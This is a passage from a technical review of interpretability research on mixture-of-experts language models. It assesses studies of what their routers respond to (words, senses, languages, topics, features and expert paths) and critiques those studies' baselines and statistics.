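| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 6 of 64 | 80% |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 75% |
| *Baseline: the word's most common class, without routing* | | 91% |

The most important number in the table is the 91% baseline, which a good classifier could reach if a path revealed only which word a token belongs to. All six results are below it, so they are compatible with routers that respond to words and have no separate sensitivity to grammar. The data split makes this more likely, because the researchers assigned individual tokens to the training and test sets. The same word could therefore appear in both, and the classifier could learn the usual path of "the" together with its class.

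One could keep all occurrences of a word in either the training set or the test set, so that the classifier has to predict the class of words it has never seen. Words that belong to two classes would be a better test. If "record" takes a different path as a noun than as a verb, and the difference resembles the one between other nouns and verbs, word identity can't explain it.

The ranking of the models is also doubtful. The classifier received the experts' numbers as ordinary numerical inputs, although the numbering is arbitrary and expert 12 need not resemble expert 13. This encoding gets harder to use as the number of experts grows. The three models with 60 or 64 experts came last, so OLMoE's low score may be weak evidence about its router.

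### Word senses

*Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that separate a word from its meaning. They used six models: DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, two sizes of Mixtral and two versions of Llama 4. Each prompt asked the model to define a target word as used in a sentence, and the researchers counted how many selected experts each pair of prompts shared.

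Models that select more of their experts will share more by chance. Olson and colleagues therefore used a corrected score,

$$s=\frac{o/k-k/N}{1-k/N},$$

where $o$ is the number of shared experts, $k$ is the number selected and $N$ is the total. Random selection gives 0 on average and identical selection gives 1. If Mixtral, with $k=2$ and $N=8$, selects one expert in common, the score is $(0.5-0.25)/0.75\approx0.33$.

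The first experiment kept the target word the same and varied its sense, as with "carry" in "people carry camping gear" and "sound carries over water". Across 1,000 sentence pairs, all six models routed the word to more of the same experts when its sense was the same in both sentences than when it differed. If routing depended only on the word, there would be no such difference.

The second experiment kept the sentence and replaced the word. In a sentence that calls a show "glorious", one substitute was the near-synonym "splendid" and another was "notable", which has a different meaning. In all six models, the original word shared more experts with the near-synonym than with the other substitute.

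Both differences were statistically significant but small, at most about 0.06 on the corrected score. In DeepSeek-R1, which selects 8 of 256 experts, a difference of 0.06 is less than half an expert per layer. The effect of meaning was strongest in the middle layers, most clearly in DeepSeek-R1. Word identity had a much larger effect. In the Mixtral models, the overlap for the same word was roughly 0.7 or higher in every layer, whichever sense it had.

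The first experiment doesn't fully separate a word's sense from its context, because two sentences that use "carry" in the same sense may also have similar topics and neighbouring words. The second experiment keeps the context the same, but near-synonyms may also be more alike in how common they are or how well they fit the sentence. One example replaces "forgive" with "efface", which is rare and sounds odd there. Neither problem affects both experiments, so together they are better evidence that routing depends on meaning than either is alone.

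The same-sense pairs are needed because routing also changes when the meaning stays the same. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that, in a model with very small experts, 86% of the experts used for identical tokens differed between contexts. It is hard to tell how much of this difference is due to meaning without the same figure for contexts that preserve the meaning.

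### Languages

Translation keeps the meaning roughly constant while changing almost every word. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied four models using texts translated from English into 12 other languages. They averaged the gate values over all tokens of a text, because words in different languages don't line up one to one. They then measured how far this average distribution was from the one for the English version, on a scale from 0 to 1, and corrected for routing becoming more concentrated in later layers.

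In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the distance was large in the first and last layers and much smaller in between, for every language. The other models mostly showed the same pattern, but OLMoE, which was trained on English, showed it clearly only for languages it can partly process, such as French and Chinese. The middle layers thus use many of the same experts for texts that share a meaning but hardly any words, which would not happen if the router responded only to word identity.

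The distance was also smaller for languages the model understood better. The correlation between distance and reading comprehension was between −0.95 and −0.80 in OLMoE's middle layers and between −0.60 and −0.40 in gpt-oss-20b. For Bambara, which the models barely understand, the distance stayed large throughout. These results do not show that shared experts cause understanding. The router takes the hidden state as input, so a model that understands both versions may route them to the same experts because it represents them similarly.

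Topic showed the opposite pattern to language, though a weaker one. The distance between mathematical or medical texts and general English texts was greatest in the middle layers. Someone who looked only at the first and last layers, where language matters most, could therefore underestimate the effect of topic.

Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues also looked for individual experts that specialised in one kind of text. They scored each expert by subtracting the share of general English tokens on which it ran from the share in the other kind of text. An expert that ran on 50% of mathematical tokens and 15% of general ones would score 0.35. With a threshold of 0.3, no expert in any of the four models specialised both in a task (mathematics or medicine) and in languages other than English.

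This separation is striking, but few experts passed the threshold, with only nine doing so for mathematics in the middle layers of gpt-oss-20b. If one expert in ten specialised in other languages, independently of its role in mathematics, there would be about a 39% chance that none of those nine did. The result is more convincing because it holds in all four models.

They then raised the logits of the mathematics experts in the middle layers while the models solved problems in ten other languages. Average accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.0% in Qwen3, with similar or larger gains in two other models. Raising the logits slightly outside those layers made performance worse. These results support the distinction between layers, which predicted where the change would help.

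### A standing committee in every domain

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Specialization* that a small "standing committee" of experts does most of the processing in every domain, which seems to contradict much of this evidence. They studied OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test whose 57 subjects they grouped into nine domains.

Their method works as follows:

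1. Record the gate values at the last token of each question, in every layer.
2. Average them by domain and rank the experts within each domain.
3. Keep the experts that are among the top $k$ in more than 80% of domains, where $k$ is the number the model selects per token. With nine domains, this means at least eight.
4. Of these, keep the ones with the best trade-off between a high average rank and a stable rank. They form the committee.

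The committees had one to five members and received up to 70.5% of the routing weight. This sounds like extreme dominance, but most of it follows from top-k selection. An expert that always runs and gets an even share of the weight accounts for 1/8 of the total in a model that selects eight. Compared with that, the committees get only a little extra:

| Model and layer | Committee members among selected experts | Their share of the weight | Even share |
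|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 8 | 2 of 8 | 29.7% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 33 | 5 of 8 | 67.0% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, layer 19 | 4 of 6 | 70.5% | 66.7% |

The same applies to the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that Wang, Xu and colleagues use as further evidence. If the same $k$ of $E$ experts always ran with equal weights, the coefficient would be $1-k/E$, which is 0.88 for OLMoE, 0.91 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.94 for Qwen3. The measured values are 0.90, 0.92 and 0.95, respectively.

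Wang, Xu and colleagues found that the selected experts are nearly the same in every domain. For each pair of domains, they divided the number of experts selected for both by the number selected for at least one of them. The average was about 0.87 in all three models. Two random sets of 8 out of 64 experts would score about 0.07, so the overlap is far above chance.

However, the comparison uses only one token per question, the last. Multiple-choice prompts commonly end with the same text, such as "Answer:". If these prompts did too, the word, its position and the format stayed the same and only the subject varied. High overlap would then be expected, since in the other studies the same word mostly went to the same experts. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues chose not to use the last token because routing varies so much from token to token.

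Format may also contribute. Zhou and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions with open-ended tasks on the same content. The two formats shared 35% of their most important neurons, while two samples in the same format shared 61% to 67%. A committee found on MMLU may therefore partly reflect the multiple-choice format.

Wang, Xu and colleagues addressed this concern by repeating the analysis for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages. They again found small committees, with one to four members and 12% to 66% of the weight. But in the 14 layers for which they list both committees, only 8 of the 28 members found on web text also belong to the committee found on MMLU, compared with about one expected by chance. So a few experts recur across very different inputs, but most of the committee depends on the kind of text.

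A standing committee is also compatible with specialisation by topic. Suppose a model selects eight experts for each token, and five of them are the same for every subject. Those five receive 62.5% of the weight if it is evenly split. The other three can still vary between subjects reliably enough to identify the topic every time. The committee analysis describes the part of the routing distribution that subjects share, while the topic studies describe the part that varies. Wang, Xu and colleagues require some of this variation, because they build committees only from domains whose questions have sufficiently distinctive routing.

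They also propose that committee members handle reasoning and syntax, while other experts supply specialised knowledge. Their evidence is that words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" repeatedly activate the same committee members. But they counted a word only if it did so in at least three domains, a condition that chemical symbols and financial jargon could hardly have met because they rarely occur in that many.

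Suppressing the committee in any one of the three layers the researchers highlight reduced DeepSeek-V2-Lite's share of correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 12%. The committee clearly matters in some way, but the model also failed to answer more than a third of the questions, and the researchers did not suppress random experts for comparison. The damage could come from removing any highly weighted experts.

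### Separating the labels with minimal pairs

A minimal pair consists of two inputs that differ in one property and agree in as many others as possible. The studies above come close to this to different degrees:

| Comparison | Kept the same | Other possible reasons for a difference in routing |
|---|---|---|
| Texts on different topics | little | vocabulary, format |
| Nouns and verbs in ordinary text | little | word identity |
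| One word in two senses | the word | topic and neighbouring words |
| Two substitutes in one sentence | the context | how common the words are, how well they fit |
| A text and its translation | the meaning | script, word order, number of tokens |

To test whether routing depends on topic, one can put the same sentence, such as "The results are shown in the table below", after a passage on chemistry and after a passage on law, and compare the routing of that sentence only. Since its tokens are identical in both cases, any difference in routing must come from the earlier text. Repeating the comparison with two different chemistry passages provides a baseline. The passages should have the same length and format, because differences in either could also affect the routing.

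When minimal pairs are impractical, one can hold the word constant in the analysis instead. Let $M$ be the selected expert, $L$ the label and $T$ the token. The conditional mutual information,

$$I(M;L\mid T)=\sum_t p(t)\,I(M;L\mid T=t),$$

measures how much the label and the expert reveal about each other once the token is known. In the example with mathematical and legal texts, the ordinary mutual information is 0.28 bits out of a possible 1 if both kinds of text are equally common. The conditional version is 0, because each word always goes to the same expert. For the usual comparison with shuffled labels, one should shuffle them only among occurrences of the same token.

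A classifier that uses only the tokens is another useful baseline. Falke and colleagues trained one to identify which of their eight languages a token came from, and it was right 79% of the time. A classifier that predicts the language from routing with 75% accuracy would do far better than the 12.5% expected from guessing, but that would not be evidence that the router responds to anything beyond the tokens.

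## Describing experts by fine-grained features and by paths across layers

A fixed list of labels can only reveal divisions that someone thought of in advance. Suppose an expert closes brackets in LaTeX, the typesetting language of most mathematics papers. A study of topics might label it a mathematics expert, and a study of word classes might label it a punctuation expert. Three papers from 2026 instead collect the text on which an expert or a path is active, then look for what that text has in common.

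Herbst and colleagues conclude that most experts do one narrow task, which seems to contradict Lasy and colleagues' conclusion that each expert serves many unrelated purposes. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, agree with Lasy and colleagues about single experts but argue that a token's expert path across the layers has a single meaning.

### Probing the neurons inside experts

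Herbst and colleagues first asked whether neurons inside experts are easier to interpret than neurons in ordinary feed-forward layers. They used sparse probing, which tries to recognise a concept from only $k$ neurons. For each of 58 concepts, such as nouns, LaTeX superscripts and function calls, they picked the $k$ neurons whose average activation differed most between tokens with and without the concept, then trained a simple classifier on them. If the classifier needs only one neuron to recognise a concept, that neuron is more or less dedicated to the concept.

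They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision (the share of positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases found):

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The six mixture-of-experts models often came close to their best score with a single neuron, while the six ordinary models usually needed more. OLMoE also beat an ordinary model from the same family that uses about seven times as many parameters per token. Models that select a smaller fraction of their experts tended to do better.

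However, the comparison favours mixture-of-experts models. For each concept, the researchers kept the best layer of an ordinary model but the best single expert from any layer of a mixture-of-experts model. This gave them 32 candidates for the ordinary OLMo-7B, 1,024 for OLMoE and 6,144 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. When scores are noisy, the best one tends to be higher by chance when there are more candidates, and the models with the sparsest routing often have the most experts.

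Each expert's classifier also used only tokens that the router sent to that expert, so the classes can be unbalanced. If 90% of those tokens are nouns, a classifier that always predicts "noun" gets an F1 of 0.95. Choosing the best expert on one set of tokens and scoring it on another, with balanced classes, would remove both problems.

### Labelling whole experts

If neurons inside experts are fairly clean, a short label might describe a whole expert. Herbst and colleagues produced and tested such labels automatically:

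1. Run the model on 2 million tokens of varied text, cut into passages of 32 tokens.
2. For each expert, rank the passages by its largest contribution to any token (gate value times output length) and keep the top 40.
3. Show 20 of these to a language model, along with the words that the expert's output makes more likely, and ask for a label of 3 to 12 words.
4. Give a language model the label, 10 of the remaining top passages and 10 top passages of other experts in the same layer, and ask which ones fit.

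The words in step 3 come from the "logit lens". It multiplies an expert's output by the matrix the model normally uses at the end to turn a hidden state into a score for each next token.

The researchers labelled about 1,100 experts in 14 layers of three models. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, and in Qwen3-30B-A3B many exceeded 0.9. Some labels failed because they were too narrow. For one expert, 12 of the 20 passages had "this" or "that" as the subject, so the label required such a pronoun. The scoring model then accepted only one of the ten valid passages.

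The bracket-closing expert is number 17 in OLMoE's last layer. It runs on many kinds of symbols in LaTeX formulas and makes closing brackets more likely, and its label scored a perfect 1.0. To compare what an expert receives with what it promotes, the researchers divided the vocabulary into 5,000 clusters of similar tokens. They then measured how far the expert's mix of clusters differs from the layer's average, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap):

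| OLMoE expert | Main role | Tokens received | Tokens promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, expert 17 | closing LaTeX brackets | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Layer 14, expert 59 | terms from role-playing games | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Layer 9, expert 60 | pieces of Asian and African names | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The role-playing expert mostly receives common words such as "and" and "of", but it promotes words such as "raid" and "spell", so a list of the tokens it receives would not show this role.

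Herbst and colleagues also argue that experts in late layers do narrow tasks instead of covering broad domains, because the scores for promoted tokens are much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. This is weaker evidence than the individual cases, because merging clusters can never increase this kind of score. A fine division will almost always score higher than a coarse one. Even an expert for all of biology would score higher with the finer division, as long as it promoted some biological words more than others.

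In a further test, a language model used only an expert's label to write new sentences in which the expert should help predict a particular word. For one expert, the sentence was "We need to address the elephant in the room", where the expert should run on "the" and promote "room". The researchers tested 30 OLMoE experts with 20 sentences each, calculating how much every expert in the layer added to the target word's score. In most cases, the labelled expert was among the top eight contributors.

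But OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer, and the other 56 contribute exactly zero, so any expert that runs is in the top eight unless it lowers the target's score. On sentences written for other experts, the labelled expert was inactive in 80% of cases, compared with 87.5% under uniform routing. The test therefore mainly shows that the labels can predict when an expert will run on new sentences. It is weaker evidence of how much the model's prediction depends on that expert.

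### Explaining an expert by many features

Lasy and colleagues argue that each expert has to handle several kinds of content, because text contains far more kinds than a layer has experts. The kinds that share an expert may be related, like anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, or unrelated. The researchers call the unrelated case superposed specialisation.

They give two reasons to expect it. Unrelated kinds of content rarely occur together, so one expert can process both with little interference. Load balancing over small batches also makes it harder for one expert to take over a topic.

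Their method, RouterInterp, relies on sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that break a hidden state down into a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature tends to stand for one concept. The dictionaries for gpt-oss-20b contain 131,072 features, with roughly 64 or 128 active on each token, depending on the version. The method has four steps.

**Selecting features.** An expert runs if its logit is higher than the $k$-th highest logit among the other experts. The difference is its routing margin. RouterInterp estimates how much the margin would fall if a feature were absent. For example, if the margin is 0.3 and a feature contributes 0.5, the margin without the feature would be −0.2 and another expert would run instead. The method favours features that contribute more on tokens where the expert runs than on tokens where it doesn't. It assigns each feature to at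 most one expert and keeps the best 45 features for each expert.

For each feature, the researchers gather passages in which the feature is active, including some where the expert runs and some where it does not. Comparing them helps show what the expert needs besides the feature to run.

**Writing an explanation.** A language model turns these groups of passages into one description, merging groups that show the same pattern.

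A second language model tests the description on 100 new passages with some tokens highlighted. It must use the description to identify the 15 passages whose highlighted tokens went to the expert. This 15% share is close to the 12.5% of tokens that an average expert receives in both models studied.

| Basis of the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
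| List of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Labels made with the method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Explanations written from ordinary passages not sorted by feature scored 0.42 on gpt-oss-20b, so the features help. But substantial errors remain. With one version of the autoencoder, average precision was 0.47 and recall 0.64, which means finding about 10 of the 15 passages and wrongly accepting about 11 others. The language model seems to be a reasonable judge, since on 150 examples it agreed with human raters 86% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time.

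Part of the problem is that a description in words loses information. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, a classifier that used the features directly reached an F1 of 0.73 when predicting whether an expert would run. With only the strongest feature on each token, this fell to 0.19, so routing depends on many features at once. Results also depend on how accurately the autoencoder reproduces the hidden states. In layer 16, where it is least accurate, the classifier scored 0.44, while a similar classifier using the model's own neurons scored 0.56.

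### Eleven topics in one expert

The explanations often list seemingly unrelated things. Those for expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b include code and formal notation, electronic components, the endings of brand names, and injuries such as bruises.

To measure this variety, Lasy and colleagues took each expert's 20 best features, had a language model describe each one, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by topic. An expert with a single domain should have all its features in one cluster. If features fell into 50 equally large clusters at random, the expected number of clusters would be

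$$50\left(1-\left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right)\approx 16.6.$$

The averages were 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, so an expert's features are somewhat more alike than a random selection, but far from sharing a single topic.

Several choices make the experts look more varied than they may be. A true medical expert could occupy several clusters, since anatomy and diseases may fall into different ones. The clusters may also differ in size. If half of all features fell into five large clusters, chance would give about 13.4, much closer to the measured values. A better baseline would shuffle the actual features among the experts.

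Assigning each feature to only one expert can also add topics to an expert's list. If four experts all ran on medical text, they would have to divide the medical features among themselves and fill the rest of their lists with other features. Corrections for these effects would still have to be very large to reduce the 11 topics to one or two.

### What the router reads

Ye and colleagues look at the information available to the router, whose matrix $R$ has one row per expert. In gpt-oss-20b, the hidden state has 2,880 dimensions, but a layer has only 32 experts, so at most 32 directions can affect the logits. The hidden state can therefore be split into two perpendicular parts:

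$$h=h_{\text{vis}}+h_{\text{blind}},\qquad R\,h_{\text{blind}}=0.$$

Singular value decomposition finds perpendicular directions that span the rows of $R$. Projecting $h$ onto these directions gives the router-visible part, and the remainder is the router-blind part.

A router with rows $(1,0,0)$ and $(1,1,0)$ maps the hidden state $(2,1,5)$ to logits 2 and 3. Changing the 5 does not change the logits, so the visible part is $(2,1,0)$ and the blind part is $(0,0,5)$. Selected experts still receive both parts, and what they do with the blind part can affect routing in later layers.

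Ye and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the top-ranked expert from each part, in six models:

| Part of the hidden state | Expert in this layer | Expert in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Visible to the router | about 99% | about 35% |
| Not visible to the router | about 67% | about 65–75% |

The 99% is unsurprising, since the visible part determines the logits. The blind part cannot influence the choice of expert in that layer, yet it predicts the choice 67% of the time, because both parts describe the same token in the same context. So predicting routing from a property doesn't show that the router responds to it. RouterInterp's feature selection is less exposed to this problem, because it estimates each feature's effect on the routing margin.

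The second column suggests that experts and attention transform information the current router cannot read, making some of it visible to the next router. Consistent with this, the visible part changes much more from one layer to the next than the blind part does.

Ye and colleagues also found that a token's language, identity and position were easier to recover from the blind part than from the visible part, especially in the middle layers. They conclude that routing in those layers largely ignores such surface properties. This fits the finding by Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues that routing differs between languages mainly in the first and last layers. But in gpt-oss-20b the blind part has at least 2,848 dimensions and the visible part at most 32, so the blind part should contain more information about almost anything. A comparison using 32 random directions would be fairer, but Ye and colleagues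 don't report one.

### Grouping tokens by their path

One layer's choice among 32 experts sorts tokens only coarsely, but the combined choices of nine consecutive layers can sort them finely. Ye and colleagues recorded the top-ranked expert in layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b for about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish, and grouped the tokens that had the same top expert in all nine layers. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and *grasa*, the Spanish word for fat.

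In a comparison of 500 paths of the colon in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the paths differed visibly between Python type annotations, colons before lists and clock times. But type annotations occur in code and time separators occur between digits, so the path may reflect the surrounding text as well as the colon's function.

Paths are narrower than experts, as expected. Nine layers with 32 experts each allow $32^9$ paths, about 35 trillion, for only 10 million tokens. An average expert is the top choice for about 300,000 of these tokens in each layer, while far fewer share a full path. Small groups of tokens with similar hidden states tend to be more uniform than large ones, whatever the grouping method.

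An experiment by Ye and colleagues helps to separate the two explanations. In each layer, they sorted the hidden states into 32 clusters, using the visible part, the blind part or the whole state. They then grouped the tokens that shared a cluster in all nine layers. An automated rating found about 95% or more of the groups interpretable in all three cases, so having a single meaning isn't specific to groups based on the part that drives routing. The visible part gave the most varied groups. Ten tokens sampled from a group contained 4.3 distinct tokens on average, compared with 1.4 for the whole state and 1.1 for the blind part.

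Most groups based on the blind part contained only repeats of one word, while groups based on the visible part brought together different words with a similar function, which is more useful. This result supports the claim that the information driving routing is more abstract than the rest of the hidden state, which is a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title.

Athmaram and colleagues, whose main experiments force tokens onto chosen paths, provide independent evidence. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they found that the three uses of the colon had different experts in 26 of the 32 layers they compared. They also found that, on average across layers, 47% of tokens from religious contexts went to the most common expert, compared with 19% of generic tokens. The "religion path" consists of the most common expert in each layer, so few tokens are likely to follow all of it.

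They also built paths for six concepts in four models. Each concept had its own path in the two models that select eight experts per layer, but several concepts shared a path in the models that select four and six. The models also differ in other ways, but this pattern is a reason to repeat the analysis of Ye and colleagues on more models, since gpt-oss-20b selects only four experts per layer.

### How far the accounts can be reconciled

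A neuron can have one meaning even if its expert has many, so finding such neurons is not evidence against superposed specialisation. An expert might have one neuron for bruises and another for resistors, and the router could send it both kinds of text. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) reports that, in small artificial models with ten experts, some experts represented several features without mixing them. These experts ran less often on arbitrary input, but much more often when one of their features was present.

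Moving from experts to paths also changes what has to be explained. Thousands of paths, each with its own meaning, can run through the same expert. Ye and colleagues and Lasy and colleagues agree on this, and Lasy and colleagues suggest that paths may be a better unit of study.

Much of the disagreement about single experts comes from the tests. Herbst and colleagues report F1 scores above 0.8 for most of their labels, but the same method scored only 0.38 and 0.31 in the test by Lasy and colleagues. One reason is the proportion of positive examples. Suppose a label has a precision and recall of 0.8 on 10 positive and 10 negative passages. It correctly accepts 8 and wrongly accepts 2. At the same rates, it would correctly accept 12 of 15 positives and wrongly accept 17 of 85 negatives:

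$$\text{precision}=\frac{12}{29}\approx0.41,\qquad \text{recall}=0.8,\qquad F_1\approx0.55.$$

The label is equally good in both tests, but its score falls from 0.8 to 0.55.

The choice of passages probably accounts for much of the rest. Two million tokens make 62,500 passages, so the top 40 are less than 0.1% of them. A label based on these can accurately describe an expert's largest contributions and still fail on passages where the expert runs with an ordinary weight. Lasy and colleagues tested labels on all kinds of passages in which the expert runs, and instructed their scoring model to reject matches based only on a shared word or topic. In this test, 19% of the OLMoE labels made with the older method scored exactly zero.

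The stricter test is more relevant to someone reading gate values, who wants to know what the model is likely to be doing when, say, expert 17 runs on a token. A label that fits only the strongest 0.1% of cases isn't enough for that, although it can still help the reader find the expert's clearest effects.

The disagreement is also partly about what counts as one role. The 11 topics describe the text that causes an expert to be selected, while the label "closes LaTeX brackets" describes the expert's effect on the next token. Features about variables, fonts and matrices may all lead to the same closing bracket. Even expert 2, whose examples include bruises and resistors, may have a more consistent role than it seems to. Several of its examples are pieces of longer words, such as "bruis", "abras" and the "rect" of "rectifiers", so it may partly complete words that are split into several tokens.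 The code and notation on its list don't fit this idea.

Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group inputs by similar meaning or by the similar processing they need. Applying both methods to the same experts would help answer this. If an expert's features cover 11 topics but its output promotes the same narrow set of tokens for all of them, the expert has a single task. If the promoted tokens also fall into unrelated groups, superposed specialisation is the better description.

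Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, provide evidence that expert identity is at least a useful way to divide up the features. In one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, they gave each of the 128 experts its own dictionary of 512 features and used only the dictionaries of the eight experts selected for each token. This explained 51.8% of the variance in the weighted expert outputs. The figure was 48.1% when they kept the number of features the same but assigned dictionaries by an expert's rank for that token, and 38.7% when they reassigned the dictionaries to experts at random for each text sequence.

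Some of this advantage is built in, because each expert's output is limited to at most 704 of 2,816 dimensions. Knowing which expert ran therefore narrows down the possible outputs even if the expert has no recognisable role. Bistras and Johnson did not test whether the features mean anything to people, but separate dictionaries would allow a cleaner count of topics because a feature could appear in several experts' dictionaries.

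*Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* introduces the Semantic Specialization Index, which measures specialisation using sparse autoencoder features. The index did not change steadily in one direction during training, and it did not keep rising as the models got better at predicting text. Two models may therefore differ in specialisation because they trained for different lengths of time, and a better model need not have experts that are easier to describe.

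Ye and colleagues conclude that word identity hardly affects routing in the middle layers, but Olson and colleagues found that Mixtral sends the same word to mostly the same experts in every layer, whatever its sense. Both results may be right for the models studied, because Ye and colleagues considered only the top-ranked expert and did not include Mixtral among their six models. Measuring how many of the four selected experts in gpt-oss-20b stay the same when a word is repeated would test this directly.

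## Other reasons why gates match labels

Shuffling the labels shows whether a match between gates and subtasks could be due to chance. A match that passes this test may still come from something that tends to accompany the subtask, or from details of the model's training. Those details can also hide a match that would otherwise appear. Each possibility calls for its own check:

| Possible explanation | Check |
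|---|---|
| Inputs from one subtask have similar hidden states for another reason | Compare pairs of inputs whose hidden states are equally far apart |
| The texts share an author, style or template | Vary these and keep the subtask the same |
| The gates on a prompt reflect its format | Record the gates during generation too |
| Load balancing hides differences between subtasks | Compare models that differ only in how they balance |
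| The rest of the network adapted to an arbitrary router | Train with a frozen random router and score its gates |

The similarity of hidden states is the most general explanation, because it follows from the router's formula whatever the text is about.

### Similar hidden states get similar logits

If $P$ is the matrix of a linear router, the logits of two tokens with hidden states $h_i$ and $h_j$ differ by $Ph_i-Ph_j=P(h_i-h_j)$. The norm $\lVert P\rVert$ is the largest factor by which $P$ can lengthen any vector, so

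$$\lVert Ph_i-Ph_j\rVert\le\lVert P\rVert\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert.$$

A router with rows $(1,0,0)$ and $(1,1,0)$ has a spectral norm of about 1.62, so if two hidden states are 0.1 apart, their logits are at most about 0.16 apart, whether or not the tokens belong to the same subtask.

Similar logits usually select the same experts, but not always. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues, 2026) proves that the selection stays the same if every logit changes by less than half the gap between the lowest selected logit and the highest unselected one. For example, with $k=2$ and logits of 2, 1 and 0, changes below 0.5 don't affect the selection, but if the logits are 2, 0.51 and 0.50, a change of 0.02 can replace the second expert with the third.

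The simple bound can be much too loose. Suppose a router multiplies the first coordinate by 1 and the second by 10, but hidden states hardly ever differ in the second. The norm is 10, although the differences that actually occur grow by a factor of about 1. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick therefore project the hidden states onto their $r$ main directions, which singular value decomposition finds. If $\Pi_r$ is this projection, splitting the difference into two parts gives

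$$\lVert P(h_i-h_j)\rVert\le\lVert P\Pi_r\rVert\,\lVert\Pi_r(h_i-h_j)\rVert+\lVert P(I-\Pi_r)(h_i-h_j)\rVert.$$

The last term is small if the hidden states differ little outside the main directions. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, this held when the first 1,200 of 2,048 directions counted as the main ones. But the sharper bound was only slightly tighter than the other, because the trained router already responds mostly to the main directions. The actual differences between logits were far below both bounds. The remaining directions also matter for lower-ranked experts. Keeping only the first 1,200 directions left the top-ranked expert mostly the same but changed the sixth-ranked one for more than 40% of tokens.

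Measurements in the middle layers of five models fit the general argument. Tokens with similar hidden states had similar logits, and texts with similar average hidden states used similar experts. Hidden states were less similar between mathematical texts and general web texts than between texts from the same collection. These differences in similarity offer a simple explanation for the topic patterns that other researchers found.

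### Different hidden states can use the same experts

Two hidden states can produce the same gates even when they are far apart, because they may differ only in directions that don't affect the router's logits. In gpt-oss-20b, at most 32 of 2,880 directions can affect the logits. Labzin and colleagues point out that one of these only shifts all the logits equally, which leaves at most 31 that matter for the selection. Top-k selection then discards most of the remaining detail.

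Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick call hidden-state similarity "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert usage, but in their own measurements, pairs with very different hidden states sometimes had similar logits, which contradicts "necessary". A shared expert is therefore weak evidence that a model treats two inputs alike. This makes it less surprising that Lasy and colleagues found about 11 topics among a single expert's features.

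The bound suggests a way to test a match. In the arithmetic task, one could compare pairs of additions with mixed pairs of one addition and one multiplication, choosing pairs whose hidden states are equally far apart. If the mixed pairs still differ more in which experts they use, the router responds more strongly to the operation than to other differences of the same size. Otherwise, overall similarity is enough to explain the match.

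### Solutions, prompts and deep layers

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also tested whether routing follows categories a person would expect. They took solutions by 60 reasoning models to 30 questions from HMMT, a mathematics competition, and compared which experts process these texts in three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounts for 80% of the routing. They measured the overlap between two sets as the share of their combined experts that appear in both.

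Solutions by different models to the same question overlapped by about 60%. Solutions by one model to different questions overlapped about as much, while repeated solutions by one model to the same question overlapped far more. The model that wrote a solution therefore affected the overlap about as much as the question did.

The 60% overlap is hard to judge without knowing the size of the sets. If a model used all its experts equally, 80% of them would account for 80% of the routing, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 67%. If half the experts accounted for 80% of the routing, random sets would overlap by about 33%. The question is also a crude label, since two correct solutions can use different steps. Comparing matching steps written by different models would separate the effect of the operation from that of the author's style.

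As in the word-sense experiments of Olson and colleagues, context changed the routing of identical words. In its first layer, gpt-oss-20b routed "apple" to many of the same experts in everyday text and in code, but the overlap was smaller in later layers. A six-token sentence placed in an everyday and a medical context gave a similar result, though each of these findings comes from a single example.

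Routing on a prompt poorly predicted routing on the answer. The researchers gave the model Ling-mini pairs of requests to explain different concepts in the same style, to explain one concept in plain or mathematical language, or to solve competition problems in different languages. Both prompts in each pair used nearly the same experts. During generation, the similarity stayed high for some pairs and fell sharply for others, and the prompts' routing did not indicate which pairs would diverge.

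This is a small test on one model, but it shows how easy it is to read the gates on the wrong tokens. A label such as "mathematical explanation" describes the answer, while the prompt contains only the instruction to write one. If the label refers to work that the model does while answering, the relevant gates are those on the answer's tokens.

Unrelated prompts can use even more similar sets of experts in deep layers. In later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon used nearly the same experts. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers, chosen by how often they ran on one handwritten paragraph, raised prediction error by less than 10% on prompts about four topics. The error rose substantially when the texts included answers, so the removed experts did matter.

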